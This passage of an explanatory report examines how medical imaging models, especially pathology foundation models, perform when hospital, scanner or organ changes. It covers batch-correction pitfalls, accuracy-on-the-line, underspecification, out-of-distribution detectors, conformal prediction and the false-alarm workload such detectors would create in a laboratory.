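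The hospital can also affect the diagnosis of whole slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in five steps while keeping the number of training slides fixed. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell as the correlation rose, though CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on both images and text, lost little accuracy on breast cancer.

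### Attempts at repair

Some methods correct the images or embeddings without changing the foundation model. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital but did not eliminate it. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another, stain normalisation made little difference. Adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second network can work out the hospital from its embeddings, generally made the results worse.

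Zhang and colleagues' own method instructs a general-purpose AI model to describe the tissue in words while ignoring colour and brightness, then turns the description into an embedding. It stayed almost perfect in the reversed lymph-node test. In a similar test on lung cancer, its accuracy fell, but it was the only method whose AUROC stayed above 0.5.

Other developers retrain the foundation model itself, usually by low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The developer freezes these and adds the product of two smaller tables, one 1,000 by 32 and the other 32 by 1,000, so only 64,000 numbers need training.

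Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* that foundation models performed worse on outside data in three collections of slides. They then trained a low-rank adapter on images with strong artificial changes. The adapted models showed fewer signs of information about the dataset, but the researchers say only that the embeddings "may" be more robust.

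*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* used real variation instead. It trained adapters on PLISM, a public collection in which laboratories stained sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each one on seven scanners. For each tile, the model learned to pick out the matching piece of tissue from 900 candidates. The candidates all shared one combination of stain and scanner, different from the tile's, so the model could not find the match by colour. The table compares the average PathoROB index after this training with the results of *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, in which the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models.

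| Model | Before | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After adaptation on PLISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

These are large gains, and most scores on ordinary tasks also rose. But at an index of about 0.9, roughly one in ten of the neighbours the index counts still comes from the same hospital but has different biology. The averages also hide some weak results. Phikon, an older model, reached only 0.24 on Camelyon after Waiv's fine-tuning, and calibration got worse in several of the models adapted on PLISM.

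Both sets of figures come from the developers. Waiv had not published its training method by September 2026, so nobody else could repeat it. The PLISM team published its code, but it used the PathoROB index to decide which version of each model to keep. This probably makes its PathoROB scores a little too high.

### When hospitals treat different patients

With matched slides, a model can learn to ignore every difference between two scans of the same section without losing any biological information, because both scans show the same cells. Comparing stains requires neighbouring sections, which contain almost the same tissue. A correction that compares one hospital's patients with another's is riskier, because some of the differences between the patients may be biological.

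Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage differed between hospitals for every cancer type they examined. If one hospital treats mostly advanced tumours, signs of advanced disease also help identify that hospital. A correction that removes everything associated with the hospital will remove some of those signs. For this reason, De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely remove a hospital's influence from existing embeddings without introducing bias.

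Carretero and colleagues measured how well ComBat, a widely used correction, works. Statisticians developed it for gene-activity data. It estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the measurements, then reverses those changes while trying to preserve biological differences. They applied it to six foundation models on four datasets, with two ways of combining tiles into a diagnosis, for a total of 48 set-ups. Their score averages accuracy over all the levels of correlation between hospital and diagnosis.

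ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 set-ups. The average loss was small, at 0.63 percentage points, but the results varied between datasets. ComBat raised the score in 9 of 12 set-ups on lymph nodes but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast-cancer subtypes, where KEEP's score fell from 85.7 to 77.2 in the worst case. Carretero and colleagues suggest that the correction may remove information that the classifier needs.

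### Laboratory and cell type in single-cell data

Single-cell researchers also have trouble separating the effect of the cell type from the effect of the laboratory when one laboratory supplies most of the cells of one type. Nadig and colleagues removed the monocytes from a single blood collection, which is in effect like testing a new organ from the same hospital.

Batch correction can also erase or distort biology here, as an invented example shows. A gene has an activity of 10 in monocytes and 2 in T cells, and two laboratories measure it perfectly, so there is no batch effect to correct. Laboratory 1 has 80 per cent monocytes and 20 per cent T cells, and laboratory 2 has the reverse. Their averages are 8.4 and 3.6. An analyst who assumes that this gap is technical subtracts each laboratory's average from its own cells:

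| Cells | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monocytes, laboratory 1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Monocytes, laboratory 2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| T cells, laboratory 1 | 2 | −6.4 |
| T cells, laboratory 2 | 2 | −1.6 |

A monocyte from laboratory 1 is now closer to a T cell from laboratory 2 than to a monocyte from laboratory 2. The correction has created a batch effect where there was none. If laboratory 1 had measured only monocytes and laboratory 2 only T cells, the correction would have moved every cell to 0 and erased the difference between the two types.

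Harmony aligns matching cells instead of each laboratory's data as a whole. It should avoid the error in the table because both laboratories have cells of both types. But if only one laboratory measured a cell type, those cells have no match in the other laboratory's data, and Harmony may align them with the wrong type.

The scores that researchers use to check a correction may not reveal the mistake. Grisi and colleagues mention two common ones, kBET and LISI, which measure how well cells from different batches mix. If a correction wrongly merges one laboratory's monocytes with another's T cells, the batches mix better and the score can improve. Researchers therefore also need to check that known cell types stay separate, which requires some cells of both types from the same laboratory.

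## Does a good score under one shift predict a good score under another?

A good score under one shift predicts a good score under another only to a limited extent. Models that do well on familiar data often do well on shifted data too, which helps in choosing between models of very different quality. But how much the score drops depends on the shift, and two models with the same score under one shift can score very differently under another. A good score on a held-out organ is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at a new hospital or on a new scanner.

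### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the premise comes from ordinary photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models on tasks such as naming the animal in a wildlife picture. They tested each model on new images from the training distribution and on images from a different one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

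For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation between models when the second dataset was a careful re-creation of the first, and 98 per cent when it contained satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for images from wildlife cameras in new places, at 88 per cent for pretrained models and 54 per cent for models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

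The line is straight only after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 0.5 into 0 and stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The slope a and the offset b depend on the shift. Here are two invented shifts, both with b = 0:

| | Familiar data | Shift with a = 0.7 | Shift with a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
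| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Model 1 stays ahead under both shifts, so a developer who can assume the scores fall on a line may choose it without testing on any shifted data. But its score drops by less than 0.08 under the first shift and more than 0.20 under the second, and the developer can't work out the second drop from the first. In Miller and colleagues' simplified theory, the value of a falls when the shift brings diseased and healthy cases closer together or makes each group more varied. A faded stain might do the first and a noisy scanner the second. Both effects depend on the new data, so a developer can't determine them from a score on other data.

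Miller and colleagues suggest that if models' scores under one shift have a linear relationship with their ordinary test scores, the same will probably be true under similar shifts, and the model with the best ordinary test score is then the best choice. If so, ranking models doesn't require a held-out organ, because the random split would already give the same order.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial way around the unknown slope. It reports that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other also tends to follow a line, with nearly the same slope and offset as the line for accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a hospital could run several networks on its own slides and estimate the drop in accuracy. It would still need slides from the new setting, which a test on another organ does not provide.

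### Tissue slides that leave the line

The one medical dataset in Miller and colleagues' experiments was an exception. It contains images of small patches of lymph node from breast-cancer patients, and the test images came from a hospital left out of training. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's scores over ten training runs. Strong artificial changes to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

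The same shift can also raise a model's score on some findings and lower it on others. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) took a chest X-ray model trained on data from Maryland and tested it on data from Spain. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia and from 0.82 to 0.91 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), but fell from 0.81 to 0.74 for nodules and from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration. Differences in what the labels mean may explain part of this. The pneumonia result alone would have been misleading about nodules.

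### The wrong kind of shift

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, across seven image collections, careful ordinary training matched the best methods designed to cope with shifts. This could mean that incidental cues, such as pen marks on cancer slides, seldom do much harm.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) instead argue that the tests are at fault. If a cue points to the right answer in both the training and test data, a model that relies on it will do well on both. A test can expose this reliance only if the cue stops working or reverses. In that case, the strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data should disappear, but most leading benchmarks still show it.

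ColoredMNIST is a toy dataset of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour is a good guide to the answer in two groups of images and a misleading one in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups but poor accuracy on the third. Adding another group in which colour was a good guide still left a large gap between the worst score and the typical one. Adding a group in which the link between colour and answer was reversed brought the two scores much closer.

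Tests on held-out organs have this weakness when the slides come from the training hospitals, because the hospital signature carries over to the new organ. A strong linear correlation between scores may mean the test is bad, but it may also mean that none of the models relied on such cues.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends improving tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations. A more everyday example in pathology would be a laboratory that replaces its scanner or stops marking slides.

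The line can even slope downwards, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Tissue tiles that take their label from the whole slide are one example of noisy data.

### Patients hidden by the average

Models' accuracy on familiar data can correlate strongly with their overall accuracy on a new dataset, even when the models that did better on familiar data do worse for many of the new patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the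 correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86.

The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a set of test images on which that correlation was as low as possible. It found a set of 55,000, 77 per cent of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60, so the upward trend must have come largely from the other 23 per cent. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs, an enlarged heart or an enlarged central chest.

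Two checks suggest that this result is real, even though searching for a bad result will often turn one up. The researchers measured the correlation on models not used in the search. They also selected just the images that models most often got wrong, and the correlation was then near zero instead of negative. The correlation of −0.60 describes the order of the models, not how much accuracy they lost, and no hospital would normally receive only the patients an algorithm had picked out.

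The tissue results come from testing the same 944 models at two held-out hospitals. The largest group of patches with a correlation of −0.3 contained about 35,000 of 129,838 patches at one hospital and 60,000 of 146,722 at the other. So even for one tissue and one task, a change of hospital can affect the same models differently depending on the new hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues could not say what the patches in each group had in common, because the dataset has too little information about them.

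They also tried picking the test images whose embeddings were farthest from the training images, but this did not find the groups with negative correlations. Reporting scores by distance from the training data is still useful, but an image close to that data can contain a misleading cue.

### A bound with three terms

Theory gives a limit on how badly a model can do on new data. Miller and colleagues trace this work to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published the first such bound in 2006. In its best-known form, for a model h that answers yes or no:

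new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + D + λ

D is a distance between the two distributions. Two models of the kind under study may disagree more often on one dataset than on the other, and D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors on the old and new data for the single model that does best on both combined.

If h* is that best model, then h can be wrong on new data only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new data than on old data, and on old data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

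If the old error is 0.05, D is 0.20 and λ is 0.04, the bound allows any new error from 0 to 0.29. It therefore does not predict the lines that Miller and colleagues observed. It guarantees similar scores only when D and λ are small.

Suppose a developer measures an error of 0.08 on kidney slides from hospital 1, and a buyer wants to use the detector on breast slides from hospital 2. The old error comes from the ordinary test on the training organs, and D and λ both depend on the slides at hospital 2, so the kidney score determines none of the three. If the kidney slides were treated as the old data, 0.08 would be the first term, but D and λ would then have to cover a change of both organ and hospital, and both would still be unknown.

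Researchers can estimate D from unlabelled slides, but λ depends on the correct labels in both settings. If pathologists at two hospitals would disagree on the labels for 10 per cent of a shared set of slides, λ for that set is at least 0.10, however good the model is.

Some methods try to reduce the distance between two datasets by training a network to give them similar embeddings. This can fail when the network matches the datasets on an incidental cue and loses a useful feature. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested existing adaptation methods on three image benchmarks with such cues. Most of the methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

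### The same score for different reasons

Often the training data cannot settle which features a model should use. Imagine a detector that adds up two signals, the shape of the nuclei and the darkness of the stain:

score = w₁ × nuclei + w₂ × stain

In the training laboratory, both signals are 1 for every cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, perhaps because staff stain suspected cancers for longer. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same perfect results on an ordinary test. Model A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Both classify a slide as cancer if its score is above 0.5.

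| Cancer slides | Nuclei | Stain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training organ, same laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New organ, same laboratory | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Training organ, new laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Both models pass the test on the new organ, and B passes by the wider margin. In the new laboratory, B misses every cancer.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

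In one example, the researchers trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage. They were then tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of new images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A threshold chosen for one version might therefore have been wrong for the other.

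Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also differed more from one another on some skin types than overall, which matters for fairness. This evidence is weaker because the variation seemed systematic for only one skin type, and the researchers could not rule out chance for the others.

Their experiment on everyday photographs comes closest to testing the premise directly, because it tested the same models under several shifts. Fifty networks that differed only in their random start had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on the original images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a network's scores on different kinds of damage, so its score on pixelated images did little to predict its score on images with poor contrast.

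This is consistent with the results of Miller and colleagues, whose models ranged from very poor to very good. Across such a range, a better model usually stays better. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of almost equal quality, which is closer to a hospital's choice between several products that all score about 0.95.

### Hearts from another hospital

*Beyond In-Distribution Metrics* (Vijesh, Vasu and colleagues, September 2026) tested networks that outline the heart's four chambers and two large arteries in scans, and found that their ranking changed greatly between familiar and new data. The outlines are used to make a three-dimensional model of the patient's heart. Surgeons often use such models to plan operations on children and adults with congenital heart disease, who are born with defects such as a hole between two chambers.

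They trained on CT scans from a hospital in Kochi, India, and a public set of MRI scans, then tested on ImageCHD, a public collection of 110 CT scans. nnU-Net, the standard method that outperformed SAM on the spleen, had the best Dice score on the validation scans, 0.77. On ImageCHD it fell to 0.51, while SwinUNETR, a network with a transformer at its core, reached 0.67. The table gives average scores on ImageCHD over five training runs:

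| Network | Trained on CT and MRI | Trained on CT only |
|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| CardiacSeg | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| nnU-Net | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Zhu-Net | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A developer who chose by validation score would have picked nnU-Net, which did much worse than SwinUNETR on the new scans. The validation set had only 16 scans, so its ranking was not very reliable. But the gap of 0.16 on the 110 new scans is large, and SwinUNETR kept its advantage for most diagnoses.

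The random starting point of training also affected scores here. For the aorta, nnU-Net's score had a standard deviation of 0.15 between training runs, compared with 0.01 for SwinUNETR. A developer who trained nnU-Net only once could have reported a respectable aorta score or a poor one.

The study does not show why the ranking changed. ImageCHD came from a different source and scanner, and its patients mostly had holes between heart chambers, while the Kochi patients more often had complex defects. The networks also used different image preprocessing. Vijesh and colleagues do not attribute the change to SwinUNETR's design alone or claim that the same ranking would hold on other collections.

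SwinUNETR improved a great deal after the researchers added 11 labelled ImageCHD scans to its training data, scoring above 0.76 on 22 other ImageCHD scans. A hospital with a similar problem may spend its time better outlining 11 of its own scans than comparing published scores from other hospitals.

### Comparing an organ shift with a hospital shift

The heart results cover only one organ, so they cannot show whether a good score on a new organ predicts a good score at a new hospital. Researchers could test this directly by scoring the same models on a held-out organ from a familiar hospital and on a familiar organ from a held-out hospital, then comparing the two rankings. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

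Comparing the breast-only and six-tumour networks from the 2022 MIDOG challenge comes fairly close to such a test. They scored almost the same on human bladder tumours, an organ neither had trained on, but very differently on dog breast tumours from a Vienna laboratory whose data only the six-tumour network had trained on.

Single-cell methods can also score alike under one shift and differently under another. In Maleki and colleagues' tests, scDCA and ordinary fine-tuning tied on new drugs, but scDCA did far better on a new cell line with no drug data. The new-drug test alone would have given a laboratory no reason to prefer either method.

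A buyer who cares about one hospital can measure the detector's performance there. If it is right on 90 of 100 randomly chosen local cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03, and the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. This estimate is rough, but 10,000 more kidney slides from elsewhere would not provide an estimate for that hospital.

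## Can a model tell when a case is unlike its training data?

Software can flag many unfamiliar cases, but no method does so reliably for every kind. A classifier's confidence is often a poor guide to whether a case is unfamiliar, and on some medical images it does little better than guessing. Methods that compare a case with the training data are usually better at spotting unknown diseases, but they miss subtle changes and may flag a case just because the laboratory has a new scanner.

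### High confidence in a wrong answer

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all known classes)

Suppose a classifier for stomach biopsies is trained only on normal tissue, inflammation and adenocarcinoma, and gives each slide a score z for how well it fits each class. A slide with scores of 4, 1 and 0 gets probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A lymphoma fits all three classes badly and scores −6, −9 and −10. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, and these are the same for both slides, so the classifier again gives normal tissue a probability of 0.936. As with the cell-type classifiers, the probabilities must add up to 1 even when none of the classes fits.

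*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier that was more confident in one of its answers on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The classifier names the surgical instrument in images from videos of gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper" on familiar images, it gave that answer an average probability of 79 per cent. When it gave the same answer for robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had not been trained on, the average was 94 per cent. A rule that flagged low confidence would have flagged the familiar instruments first.

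Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, cite a similar case from pathology. A classifier for two types of lung cancer confidently assigned 21.5 per cent of slides of other cancers to one of the two, even though its developers had designed it to estimate its own uncertainty.

### Three ways to raise a flag

The simplest method is to set a threshold on confidence. The developer runs the classifier on familiar cases held back from training and records the highest probability for each one. If 95 per cent of these values are above 0.7, the system can flag any new case below 0.7 and should flag about 5 per cent of familiar ones. The cell-type classifiers answer "unknown" in this way. A version that needs more computation trains several networks and averages their probabilities, which lowers the confidence where the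 networks disagree.

Another remedy is to flag a case if its embedding lies far from even the nearest training examples. A common variant, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the new embedding h with the average embedding μ of each class:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Σ describes how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. If each embedding were a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. A gap of 2 is unremarkable if the standard deviation is 2, but very unusual if it is 0.5.

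The distance can only reflect information that the embedding captures. Gutbrod and colleagues found that light smoke in the gallbladder videos was hard to detect, probably because a network trained to recognise instruments captures little information about smoke elsewhere in the picture.

The remaining approach is to build a model of normal tissue and flag images that do not fit it. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A developer trains it only on normal slides, so it should rebuild a tumour badly, and a large error flags the image. Another option, called outlier exposure, is to train a network to separate normal tissue from a large collection of other images that stand in for unknown cases.

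### Unknown diseases and misread ones

Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, tested two situations separately. In one, the slide shows a disease that is missing from the classifier's list, so every possible answer is wrong. In the other, the disease is on the list, but the slide is blurred or oddly stained and the classifier is about to misread it.

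To test whether detectors could spot unknown diseases, they removed some classes from a set of breast tumour images and a set of bowel tissue images, trained classifiers on the rest, and measured how well each detector separated the removed classes from the familiar ones. To test whether detectors could spot misreadings, they added blur, colour changes and artefacts to familiar images, and scored each detector on whether it gave its strongest warnings to the images that the classifier got wrong. A detector scores 100 if ranking the images from strongest to weakest warning puts every error ahead of every correct answer, and 0 if the ranking is no better than random.

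These are the results for one network on bowel tissue:

| Detector | Unknown tissue types (AUROC) | Misread images (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.86 | 61 |
| Average of four networks | 0.89 | 59 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.91 | 44 |
| ViM (embedding and raw scores combined) | 0.93 | 31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 23 |

The Mahalanobis distance was among the best at detecting unknown tissue but the worst of the five at detecting misclassifications, probably because a blurred slide can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. An ordinary-looking slide on the border between two classes can get probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. A confidence threshold will flag that slide, but a distance may not.

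The order was not always this clear. In one set-up on breast tumours, the distance to the nearest training examples was also best at catching misreadings. Oh and colleagues conclude that no detector is best in every case, and they suggest combining ViM with the highest probability, which takes less computation than training several networks. Their misread images were artificially damaged, so the test does not cover every change that occurs when slides come from another hospital.

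Researchers also disagree about whether a system should flag an unfamiliar image that it reads correctly. Oh and colleagues think it should not, because a robust model is meant to cope with such images. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data are often too limited for such robustness, so a warning about any change in the images can be useful. A hospital would probably want the warning when it first uses a model on a new scanner, but would find it a nuisance after testing the model there and finding no problem.

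### Detectors built for photographs

Most of these methods were developed for ordinary photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 of them on 14 medical datasets in three benchmarks, covering cells in tissue slides, surgical videos and brain MRI. The methods that work best on photographs mostly use the classifier's probabilities or raw scores, and these did badly on the medical images. Using the highest probability gave an average AUROC of 0.53 on moderately unfamiliar images. Methods based on embeddings did better. Among them, ViM averaged 0.81 and had the best overall balance between performance on photographs and on medical images.

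MDSEns came first with 0.96. It measures the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network, including early ones that respond to simple features such as edges and colours. On tissue slides, it separated images of the training tumour from images of the same tumour on other scanners almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But its performance fell sharply on a different tumour from the same laboratory and scanner, which a pathologist would want flagged. Much of its success therefore came from recognising equipment.

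The 0.96 is also inflated because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on a separate portion of the same unfamiliar datasets they used for the test. MDSEns needs some unfamiliar examples to set its weights as well. A hospital can't collect examples for either step if it doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar cases it will see.

The benchmark also gives credit for some unnecessary warnings. On tissue slides, the classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes, and the MIDOG challenges showed that software can often do this in tumours it was not trained on. A detector that flagged every new tumour type would score well on the benchmark, even though the classifier had classified many of the flagged cells correctly.

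How strange an image looks to a person is a poor guide to whether software will flag it. On the surgical videos, ViM flagged other operations with unfamiliar instruments with an AUROC of 0.81, but its AUROC was only 0.55 for eye surgery and bowel polyps, even though these look nothing like a gallbladder.

### Common findings in the stomach and colon

Dippel and colleagues built a detector to catch rare diseases. In their stomach and colon biopsies, the ten most common findings made up about 90 per cent of cases. The other 10 per cent covered 56 diseases, most of them too rare to train an ordinary classifier on.

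The researchers used outlier exposure. For the stomach, they trained a network to separate small patches of common findings from patches of colon, kidney, prostate, liver and other organs. The training data included none of the uncommon stomach diseases. To score a whole slide, they averaged the scores of the most abnormal tenth of its patches. They built the colon detector the same way.

On slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, the AUROC for uncommon findings was 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. On slides from Munich, made with a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.86, although the researchers left out Munich slides with conspicuous tears. Simply measuring the distance to common findings in the embeddings of an existing pathology model did nearly as well in Berlin, with 0.95 and 0.90. An autoencoder scored only 0.64 and 0.66, possibly because normal tissue varies so much.

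The stand-in images have to resemble the real tissue. When the researchers replaced the other organs with everyday photographs, the AUROC for the colon fell to 0.52. Tissue and photographs were so easy to tell apart that the network learned nothing useful about tissue.

The detectors did best on malignant tumours, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from the skin. This is encouraging because missing a malignant tumour would do the most harm. But 23 of the 31 malignant colon slides from Berlin showed ordinary bowel cancer, and most of the rarer tumours had fewer than six slides each. The stand-in slides also included diseased breast and lung tissue, so a breast or lung cancer that had spread to the stomach may not have been completely new to the network.

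The colon detector missed pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection seen as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface. It also had trouble with collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two subtle kinds of inflammation. Pathologists also find these hard to see and often need special stains. Still, these failures show that Dippel and colleagues go too far when they write that their approach "can be expected to detect any pathological alteration" among uncommon findings.

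### Blood cells left out of training

CytoDiffusion, a research model for microscope images of blood cells, extends the idea of modelling normal appearance. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, trained it to remove noise from images. To classify a cell, the software adds random noise to its image, and the model predicts that noise once for each known cell type. The software then picks the type with the smallest error. The model has to learn what whole cells look like, not just the features that separate one type from another, so a new kind of cell should be a poor match for what it has learned.

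In one test, the researchers left blasts, the immature cells whose presence can indicate leukaemia, out of the training data. CytoDiffusion flagged 90.5 per cent of the blasts and correctly left 96.2 per cent of the familiar cells unflagged. A standard image classifier flagged only 28.1 per cent of the blasts. Its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.98 for CytoDiffusion, according to a preprint of the same paper (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2024). CytoDiffusion also did better than the classifier when the researchers left out erythroblasts, which are immature red cells.

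This is a large improvement over a standard classifier, but the anomaly test did not include a distance-based detector, so it can't show that such an elaborate model is necessary. CytoDiffusion would also wrongly flag about eight of every 200 healthy cells, so a patient with only four blasts could be missed among the false alarms. At the reported average of 1.8 seconds per image, 200 cells would take six minutes.

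### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. The system returns a set of possible answers, such as "inflammation or adenocarcinoma", and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the procedure is:

1. Collect 99 calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right answer.
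3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer in the set. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a bad classifier will return large, unhelpful sets.

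The argument holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change any of the probabilities. A slide from an unseen organ breaks this condition. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer a probability below the 0.3 cutoff on 10 per cent of slides from the training organs but 25 per cent of kidney slides. The set will then miss the right answer on a quarter of kidney slides, with no sign of this in the output. The set can also never contain a disease that is not on the classifier's list.

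Statisticians can restore the guarantee after some changes by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This does not work for an organ with no calibration cases. A hospital could instead calibrate on 99 of its own labelled kidney slides, which would restore the guarantee until something else changed.

Even without any shift, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 slides are lymphomas, the prediction sets could omit the correct diagnosis for all of them and the overall error rate could still be below 10 per cent.

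The same ranking can limit false alarms. If a system flags a case only when its distance from the training data exceeds the 95th smallest of 99 calibration distances, it will flag at most 5 per cent of familiar cases on average. This limit does not indicate how many unfamiliar cases the system will catch.

### False alarms at 1,000 slides a day

Imagine a laboratory that reads 1,000 biopsies a day, of which 900 show common findings and 100 show something unusual. Dippel and colleagues report how many common cases their detectors could clear at three levels of sensitivity. Applied to this laboratory, their Berlin results would give:

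| Unusual slides caught | Unusual slides missed per day | False alarms per day, if all slides are stomach | False alarms per day, if all slides are colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 574 | 862 |
| 99% | 1 | 433 | 855 |
| 95% | 5 | 244 | 556 |

How much extra work those false alarms create depends on what the laboratory does with them. Suppose a pathologist takes three minutes per slide, or 50 hours for the whole day's slides. If another AI system diagnosed the unflagged slides and pathologists read only the flagged ones, they would read 532 slides at the 99 per cent setting for the stomach, which would take about 27 hours. The laboratory would save 23 hours a day but miss one unusual case a day, or about 250 in a working year. For the colon, it would save little more than two hours a day.

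If pathologists read every slide anyway and a colleague rereads each flagged one, the stomach detector adds 27 hours of work a day. About 22 of those hours are spent on false alarms. If unusual cases were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The zero in the top row is also uncertain, because Dippel and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 100 unusual slides per organ that they used to measure sensitivity. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, a model that caught all 100 could still miss up to 3 per cent of unusual slides, or three a day at this laboratory.

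Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimates in the LMU Munich news release *AI in medicine* that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. The stomach result supports this, since the detector could clear 36 per cent of common cases in the test without missing any unusual ones. For the colon, the figure was 4 per cent, rising to 22 per cent only when the researchers excluded pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis.

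These calculations also assume that the laboratory's equipment stays the same. If the laboratory started using a new scanner, a detector as sensitive to scanners as MDSEns could flag nearly all 1,000 slides.

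## What happens in clinical use that a held-out test does not measure?

A good score on a held-out organ doesn't reflect many of the things that determine whether patients benefit. How often a warning is right depends on how common the disease is in the clinic, and what happens after a warning depends on the doctor who receives it. A model with a high overall AUROC can also do badly on the hardest grade of a disease or in one group of patients. Hospitals can check many of these things by running a model on their own patients before anyone acts on its results, but not for diseases they rarely see.

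### A positive result in two clinics

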